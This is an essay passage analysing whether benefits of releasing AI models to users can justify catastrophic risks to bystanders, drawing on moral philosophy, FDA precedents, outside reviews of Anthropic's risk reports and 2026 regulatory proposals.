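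Some features would be much harder to copy. A drug company can run a trial for migraine because it knows it is selling a migraine drug, but no AI developer could run a trial for each thing people do with a chatbot. Reviews are also slow. Glas applied in 2021 and got its fruit flavours approved in 2026, and in that time an AI developer would have replaced its best model several times.

The most important difference is that dicamba's harm was visible within one season, so the EPA could approve it for two years and learn from the complaints. That approach suits common AI harms, such as bad medical advice, but not rare catastrophes. If a model had a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an epidemic, the chance of two years without one would be 98%. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, it would be 99.98%. After two years without an epidemic, a regulator would therefore have almost no evidence about which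 of these models it had approved, though it could easily see customers' gains.

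## Can benefits to users justify risks to bystanders?

Most moral theories allow people to put bystanders at some risk, since forbidding all such risk would rule out driving, but they disagree about the conditions. The usual economic test requires only that total gains exceed total losses. Critics of that test compare the strongest objections individuals could make, or require that the people at risk get a fair share of the benefits.

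The disagreement matters more for AI because the benefits and risks fall on different people. Customers choose a model, benefit from it and can stop using it. If someone used the model to engineer a disease, most of the people killed might never have used the model or had any say in its release.

Suppose a new model saves each of 100 million users 12 minutes a week, or about ten hours a year, and no rival's model would have done so. It also adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that someone will cause an epidemic that kills 10 million people. In the table, an hour is worth $20 and a life $10 million. All the figures are invented.

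| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users' gain | 100 million × 10 hours × $20 | $20 billion a year |
| Expected deaths | 10 million × 1/100,000 | 100 a year |
| Expected harm | 100 × $10 million | $1 billion a year |
| Average risk of death for each person in the world | 100 ÷ 8 billion | 1 in 80 million a year |

Users make up just over 1% of the world's population, so if the epidemic spread evenly, about 99 of the 100 expected deaths would be among bystanders.

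### Winners who could compensate losers

Under the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, explains that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the criterion in 1939, when most economists had given up on measuring and comparing people's happiness. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread but harmed landowners. He considered it a political question whether to compensate the landowners.

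The model passes easily because users could in theory pay everyone in the world 12.5 cents a year for bearing the risk, a total of $1 billion, and keep the other $19 billion. In practice, a farmer without internet access doesn't get the money or save any time.

One defence of the criterion is that if a government applies it to thousands of decisions, each person loses from some and gains from others, and most people gain overall. This is plausible for roads and tariffs but less so if the same people keep losing, and someone who dies in an epidemic can't benefit from later decisions.

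The criterion also has a logical flaw, which Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. Feldman shows that when a change makes one good more plentiful and another scarcer, both the change and its reversal can pass. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes and its reversal fails.

### Comparing individual complaints

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon rejects adding up gains and losses across people. In his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that people can object only on behalf of someone in a particular position, and that many small objections don't add up to a large one.

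In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) quotes Scanlon's best-known example. Equipment at a television station has fallen on a man called Jones and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should, however many people are watching, because no viewer's disappointment compares with Jones's pain. Bertram doubts that most people would agree.

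If the model were certain to kill someone, this reasoning would rule out its release, since losing ten hours a year is minor compared with losing a life. But contractualists disagree about uncertain harm. Endörfer imagines ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million lifetime chance of being severely injured by falling aircraft parts, so about ten of them are likely to be injured.

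"Ex ante" contractualists judge each person's complaint before anyone knows who will be hurt. They permit flights because a one in a million chance of being hurt is a weak complaint compared with having to give up flying. "Ex post" contractualists count the full injury, because someone is almost certain to suffer it. They forbid flights unless the victims will get enough compensation.

On the ex ante view, the AI model passes, because a 1 in 80 million chance of death is a weaker complaint than the loss of ten hours a year. However, this view is most permissive when a danger is spread thinly. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. The only available repairman could stop it but would have a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Hansson thinks it can be rational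 to spare the repairman. But anyone who compares only individual chances has to spare him, even though this means about ten expected deaths instead of one. A global epidemic would spread the danger even more thinly. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues that the ex ante view has implications most contractualists would find very hard to accept.

The ex post view has the opposite problem. Endörfer counts a harm in full only if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. A chatbot whose medical advice killed 100 people every year would therefore fail this test. The model in the example might pass, because in any given year there is a 99.999% chance that it kills nobody, even though both have the same expected number of deaths. Contractualists could reduce this problem by judging many releases together, since a disaster that is unlikely after one release may be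 likely after hundreds. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm that occurs and the risks people have to live under.

People who favour adding up everyone's benefits and harms can object that the users save a billion hours a year, or about 114,000 years of human time. If each of the 100 expected victims would have lived another 40 years, the expected loss is only 4,000 years of life. Societies make similar trade-offs when they set speed limits. Endörfer accepts that the ex post view is demanding, and suggests that speed limits that are almost certain to lead to deaths may be wrong.

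Contractualists can give more weight to benefits that are as serious as the harm. Endörfer gives the example of ambulances that are allowed to ignore traffic rules. If they run over one person but save two who would have died waiting, the second life saved can break the tie. But they should not run red lights to deliver medicine for a cold. Similarly, if the AI model also prevented 300 deaths a year in hospitals, those patients would have as strong a complaint against withholding it as the epidemic's victims would have against releasing it. A developer that wanted to satisfy contractualists would therefore report lives saved separately from time saved, instead of converting both to dollars.

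Both kinds of contractualist can also object to a missing safeguard. Endörfer quotes Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. A bystander could therefore object to a release that lacks an effective filter when the filter would barely reduce users' benefits, even if the release would do more good than harm without it.

### A fair system of risks

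Hansson begins with a right not to be put at risk by others, and looks for the conditions that override it. A larger gain to someone else can't be enough, because then a factory could poison its neighbours whenever its customers gained enough. But if each risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, almost all technology would be illegal. For example, you couldn't drive past someone's house unless your trip benefited them.

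Hansson therefore considers exchanges of risk. You put other people at risk when you drive, and they do the same to you. The exchange can be indirect, as when you live near a factory whose products you never buy, and someone else lives near a factory that makes something you use. But if the rule were only that everyone must benefit from these exchanges, a society could satisfy it by giving one class nearly all the danger and leaving that class only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule allows people to put someone at risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits that person.

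A user in Chicago who saves ten hours a year probably has little to complain about under this rule. But the developer also has to give reasons for putting at risk a farmer in Chad who has never used AI, and a worldwide total doesn't provide them.

It is hard to decide what counts as the system. If it is modern technology as a whole, almost any release could pass, because the farmer may already benefit from vaccines and mobile phones, but almost none would pass if it is only the model being released. A reasonable middle course is to consider advanced AI as a whole, including who gets cheap access and who would pay for damage. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and accepts that it needs more detail.

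Requiring everyone's consent would not work, since any one person could then block a project that affects the whole world. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) calls instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. If only Americans voted, however, people in other countries, such as a farmer in Chad, would still have no say.

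### Do bystanders gain too?

Developers can reply that bystanders also benefit, through cheaper goods, new medicines and safer software. In the example, if a life is valued at $10 million, the risk costs each person 12.5 cents a year. Users could offset that by passing on only about 5% of their gains, spread evenly across the world. If the chance of an epidemic were 1 in 1,000, the risk would cost each person $12.50 a year, or $100 billion in total, which is more than all of the users' gains.

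Bostrom (2026) makes a much bolder version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from the standpoint of people who already exist, and compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since they will all eventually die without some great medical advance. In his models, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

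If superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives, bystanders would have as much to gain as users. However, bystanders have not agreed to the risk, as a patient normally agrees to surgery, and an old or very ill person has more reason to take it than a healthy child. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The argument also gives little support for releasing a model that only saves users 12 minutes a week. To use it, a developer would have to show that its release brings the medical advances closer.

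For ordinary releases, each kind of gain to bystanders needs its own evidence:

- For cheaper goods, prices should fall more where firms adopted the model than in similar markets where they didn't. If firms keep their savings as profit, few bystanders gain.
- For medicine, the model should have contributed to a treatment that works, and people who bear the risk should be able to get it. A promising molecule doesn't yet help them.
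- For software, successful attacks on people outside the customer's firm should become rarer or less damaging. A count of flaws found doesn't show this.

The developer should also subtract bystanders' losses, such as the wages of people whose jobs disappear. The usage counts in Anthropic's risk reports don't measure any of these effects, because they cover only people who use the model.

### Good uses and bad uses

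A developer that takes credit for the good its customers do with a model should also count the harm they do, because both depend on someone else's decision. A scientist who designs a vaccine with the model's help chooses the goal and does much of the work, and so does an attacker who designs a pathogen. If the attacker's choice means that the harm is not a consequence of the release, then by the same reasoning neither is the vaccine.

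This doesn't mean good and bad uses are equally common or important. If the model's users gain $20 billion a year and fraudsters use it to steal $3 billion they could not otherwise have stolen, the developer can still report a large net benefit. But leaving out the fraud would be as misleading as subtracting rivals' contributions from the risks but not the benefits.

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that credit and blame follow different rules for people who use AI. A person normally has to show effort or talent, or make some sacrifice, to deserve credit for a good result, but carelessness is enough to deserve blame for a bad one. A student who submits an essay that ChatGPT wrote therefore deserves little credit if it is good, but can deserve full blame if it spreads a harmful falsehood.

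Developers often want credit for good uses of their models and little blame for bad ones. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue for the reverse, but their argument is about users, so it doesn't directly refute the developers' position. Developers also put a lot of skill and effort into their models, and may deserve considerable credit. But if carelessness is enough to blame a user, it should also be enough to blame a developer that leaves out an obvious safeguard.

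The terms of service for AI models usually make customers responsible for how they use the model, and forbid dangerous uses. These terms can settle whether the developer or a customer, such as a hospital, pays when something goes wrong between them, but not what either owes a bystander who never agreed to them. A ban on building weapons reduces the danger only if attackers obey it or the developer can enforce it.

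### Blame and prediction

The best defence of treating good and bad uses differently is that responsibility for a deliberate crime lies with the criminal, not with whoever supplied the tool. If a shop sells a kitchen knife and the buyer stabs someone, most people blame only the buyer. The shop meant to help people cook, and would have refused the sale if it had known the buyer's plan. Likewise, a developer tries to help its customers and uses filters to prevent attacks. It is reasonable to give the developer credit when a customer uses its model to make a vaccine, but to blame the attacker when someone uses it to make a pathogen.

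This defence has limits even as an account of blame. A shop that keeps selling knives to people who say they plan a stabbing shares the blame, and a developer that knows its filters are failing may be in a similar position. The defence also doesn't cover accidents, or a model that causes harm on its own, because no human criminal is involved.

More importantly, a release decision depends on a forecast of its effects, and blaming the attacker doesn't change that forecast. An insurer can blame burglars entirely for break-ins and still expect 1,000 of them next year. In the example, the expected number of deaths is 100 a year however much blame the developer deserves. Customers' gains belong in the decision because they are also part of the forecast.

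A developer could decide that it is responsible only for its own actions, and ignore what other people do with its model. It would then also have to ignore its customers' gains, which were its reason for taking the risk.

### Harm that nobody can repair

The Kaldor-Hicks criterion depends on whether those who gain could compensate those who lose, which is hardest to imagine for a catastrophe. Before the epidemic, users could pay everyone 12.5 cents. Afterwards, at $10 million for each of 10 million deaths, compensation would total $100 trillion, or 5,000 years of the users' gains. The dead could not receive the money, and if a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay. Endörfer treats death as a harm that cannot be fully compensated, since nothing can make the victim as well off as before.

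Even a calculation that ignores compensation is very sensitive to the estimated chance of disaster.

| Added chance of the epidemic each year | Expected harm | Users' gain minus expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $0.1 billion | $19.9 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $19 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | −$80 billion |

The developer's own analysis could also be wrong. Suppose it estimates the chance at 1 in 100,000, but there is a 2% chance that its reasoning is badly mistaken and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then

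*0.98 × 1/100,000 + 0.02 × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 4,800.*

Expected harm rises to about $21 billion, more than users gain. Nearly all of that harm comes from the possibility of a mistake, so measuring users' gains more precisely would hardly help. Hansson would refuse to let anyone fire a revolver at his head, even after he had checked that it was empty. He argues more generally that, for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of a risk.

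Averages are also less useful for catastrophes. If compulsory seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will actually survive each year, because chance variations largely cancel out over many accidents. Hansson argues that they can't cancel out with a nuclear war, since no number of good decisions elsewhere would offset the loss.

Häggström is also cautious about such calculations. He calculates that a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. For example, someone who tried to avoid every imaginable route to catastrophe could never cross a street.

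Häggström is more confident that risks add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development causes human extinction, and Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model. If every release carried a separate 2% chance, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases, even though each developer could truthfully say that its latest model was within the limit.

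Delaying a release can also cause irreversible harm. If the model only saves time, each user loses about two and a half hours during a three-month delay, but if it saves lives in hospitals, people die whom it would have saved. A developer should therefore count irreversible harm from both releasing and waiting. But an epidemic that kills millions of people at once can also overwhelm the hospitals and governments that survivors depend on. The same number of deaths spread over many years would be much less likely to do so.

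## Who should check the claim, and what should they require?

No outside reviewer appears to have examined the benefits Anthropic claims in its risk reports. Reviewers have examined parts of its case on risk and found faults, but the company's own executives judge the benefits. Anthropic earns money from each release and holds most of the data that could show whether customers gained from it. A customer such as a hospital knows its own results better than the developer does, but it seldom has a reason to publish them.

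### Who approves Anthropic's reports

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's specialists draft each risk report and ask colleagues for criticism. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then make the final decision. Unless that decision depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, learn of it only afterwards. The chief executive and the scaling officer could therefore approve a release on their own, even if Anthropic justified it mainly by its benefits to customers.

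Since Anthropic changed the policy in April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report or of a single section, and to approve or reject the reviewers. The trustees could ask for a review of the benefits alone. The Next Web reported in August that they had not requested any review, and Mowshowitz thinks they should at least request one next time.

Unless the Trust requests one, Anthropic promises a full outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers can't judge the risk. Together, the reviewers would see every section and could dispute any key claim, including one about benefits. But Anthropic asks them to assess risks and redactions, not whether the claimed benefits are real. Mowshowitz points out that the company can change the policy at any time, so the arrangement depends on trust.

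### What outside reviewers found

METR's published reviews cover sabotage, misalignment and automated research. The review of automated research in the February report shows what an outsider can find. METR learned that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, who judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

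The survey also opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out. Five people gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without trouble.

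A developer could easily make the same mistakes in a survey of customers. If 5 of 16 hospitals reported no gain and the developer called only those five, some would probably revise their answers upwards. An outsider would also find it harder to correct the result, because METR can test a model but not what a hospital did with it.

METR had much more access when it reviewed the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

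Readers can't check that conclusion themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Evidence about benefits should be easier to publish, because knowing how much time a hospital saved doesn't help a rival train a better model. The hospital might still object to publication.

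Three weeks before METR published those findings, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture. The company wants evaluators who hold no shares in it and know how to test advanced models. Those criteria are sensible for judging risk, but someone who checks whether patients recovered sooner needs to know medicine and statistics. Accenture would also have a conflict of interest in judging benefits, because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

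### OpenAI's committee

When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security. The directors therefore can't weigh stockholders' financial interests in those decisions, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, explains. Anthropic, by contrast, says on the page for its *Public Benefit Report* that its legal form requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with the public's benefit.

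OpenAI's rule doesn't exclude customers' gains. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could argue that hospitals' savings are part of that benefit, or even that revenue from a release will pay for the mission. The rule limits which reasons directors may use but sets no standard for their evidence.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit oversees these decisions and can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. OpenAI has not disclosed which models or why.

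In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Its members were part-time directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the board of the company they oversaw. Two directors who had recently joined both boards run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. They may understand the benefits to customers unusually well, but their own companies receive some of those benefits.

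### What a reviewer could require

The easiest requirement is for the developer to name, as a baseline, the best model that customers could already use on a given date, and to measure both gains and risks against it. Anyone could then check that the rival model existed and how well it performed. But the developer seldom knows what rivals will release next month, and asking them could break competition law. The best rival model may also be unsuitable for some customers, such as a hospital that can't send patients' records abroad, so the requirement would have to let the developer explain exceptions.

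Requiring developers to measure the gains they claim would exclude most of the errors that inflated earlier claims. A developer can often measure gains during a restricted release. For example, when Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, it could have admitted half of them, chosen at random, two months before the rest, and compared how many serious flaws each half repaired. But the organisations that waited would have stayed exposed longer. Counting only measured gains would also favour small gains that are easy to measure, such as faster paperwork, over a vaccine that might take years. A reviewer could allow projections for the vaccine, but list them separately from measured gains.

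A developer could have separate teams analyse risk and benefit, with the risk team finishing its rating before it sees the benefit analysis. This would make it harder to soften a rating because the product looked valuable. But both teams would work for the same executives, and a team whose only job is to describe benefits may start to act as an advocate. The teams would also have to agree on a baseline, and on which of them counts a benefit that reduces risk, such as better defence against hackers. Having an outsider write the benefit analysis would solve more of the problem, provided the developer shared its data.

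A developer could also be required to publish who gains and who bears the risk. A single total can hide that the gains go to paying customers in rich countries while the danger extends to everyone. The main practical objection is that a developer often sells to software firms and doesn't know who those firms' users are. It could still report what it doesn't know, so readers could see how much of the claim rests on guesswork.

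Finally, a reviewer could give unverified claims less weight, which would give developers with good evidence a reason to have it checked. Suppose a developer claims a net additional benefit of $4 billion, and the release adds $1.5 billion of expected harm. If the reviewer counts unverified gains at a quarter of their stated value, the benefit counts as $1 billion, less than the harm, and the release fails. If the developer then pays for an independent study that confirms $3 billion, the release passes.

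A developer that knows about the discount can offset it by inflating its claim to $8 billion. The reviewer could discourage this by auditing a random sample of claims and reducing all the others by the average exaggeration found in the sample. Any fixed discount would still be somewhat arbitrary, and it could delay a real benefit that is hard to verify, as Britain's caution over folic acid did.

### Credit on early evidence

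Some benefits are impossible to confirm until people use the product. The FDA has dealt with this problem since 1992 through accelerated approval. A company can sell a drug for a serious condition on early evidence, such as a tumour shrinking, if that evidence is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if the trial fails.

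Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, shows both the appeal of this approach and its main weakness. In a trial of 463 women who had already had a premature baby, about 37% of those who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The FDA approved it in February 2011, treating fewer early births as a likely sign of healthier babies. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, published in 2019, found no significant difference in births before 35 weeks (11.0% with the drug and 11.5% without) or in the babies' health.

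FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena's approval in October 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later, and the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 to withdraw approval. The FDA did so in April 2023. Makena had been on sale for twelve years, including about four after the trial failed.

Delays in confirmatory trials are common. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third of those 104 were behind schedule. Makena's trial was slow partly because American women could already get the drug and had little reason to risk getting a placebo. METR had the same trouble with programmers who refused to work without AI. Congress responded to the drug trial delays in December 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and by speeding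 up the withdrawal of approvals.

A similar rule for AI could credit a developer with a claimed gain for, say, six months, provided a study of that gain had begun before the release. If the study didn't confirm the gain in time, the credit would expire automatically and the developer would have to justify the release without it. Nobody would have to win a hearing to remove the credit. The deadline would need to apply to a kind of access, such as unfiltered biology help for vaccine laboratories, because a developer could avoid a deadline tied to a particular model by releasing a new one every few months.

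This approach is harder to justify for AI than for medicine. The women who took Makena had agreed to its risks, but while an AI developer gathered its evidence, much of the risk would fall on bystanders who hadn't agreed to it. Provisional credit is therefore hard to defend when the possible harm is a catastrophe, unless the risk is already below a cap.

### Can a developer withdraw a model?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours. It can also restore a filter or limit access to vetted customers, which would keep part of the benefit. Customers who had built products on the model would lose money and might ask for more time. The developer could reduce that loss by keeping an older model available. But switching off a model doesn't take back the answers it has already given, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who had already got the help they needed.

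Withdrawal hardly works for published weights. The developer can remove its download page and cancel the licence, but other people keep their copies. Hospitals would probably stop using the model and attackers would not, so withdrawal could remove more of the benefit than of the risk. A developer that wants credit for the benefits of publishing weights should therefore have evidence of those benefits before it publishes. It could gather much of this evidence by offering the model on its own servers for a few months.

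### What the 2026 proposals ask for

Anthropic's proposals for governments, *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), would apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

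Anthropic also describes ways for a government agency to block dangerous models. If a company's own assessment or an independent one found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite safeguards, the agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on existing ones. Governments could require the agency to go to court first.

Anthropic doesn't ask for proof of benefit in any of these obligations. Its list of what a risk report must contain omits the risk-benefit determination that its own policy requires. The agency could act once the risk was significant, whatever customers gained, so Anthropic's proposal for governments is closer to a threshold rule than to the balancing rule it applies to itself. An agency with discretion could still consider benefits informally when deciding whether to act.

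Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these measures requires a developer to prove a benefit.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic's size thresholds weaken the charge because they would exempt most start-ups, but a company that helps write its own rules can also make them too lenient. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that a leaked bill drafted by the company was not clearly better than no law, because it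 would have overridden so much state law.

A general duty to prove benefits would make regulatory capture more likely, because a company with millions of users can run trials on them, while a newcomer has no customers to study. Lawmakers could avoid most of this problem by requiring proof only from a developer that relies on benefits to justify a risk. A newcomer with a low-risk model would then not have to prove any benefits. Strict liability would remove the need for proof, but only where the developer could afford to pay for the harm.
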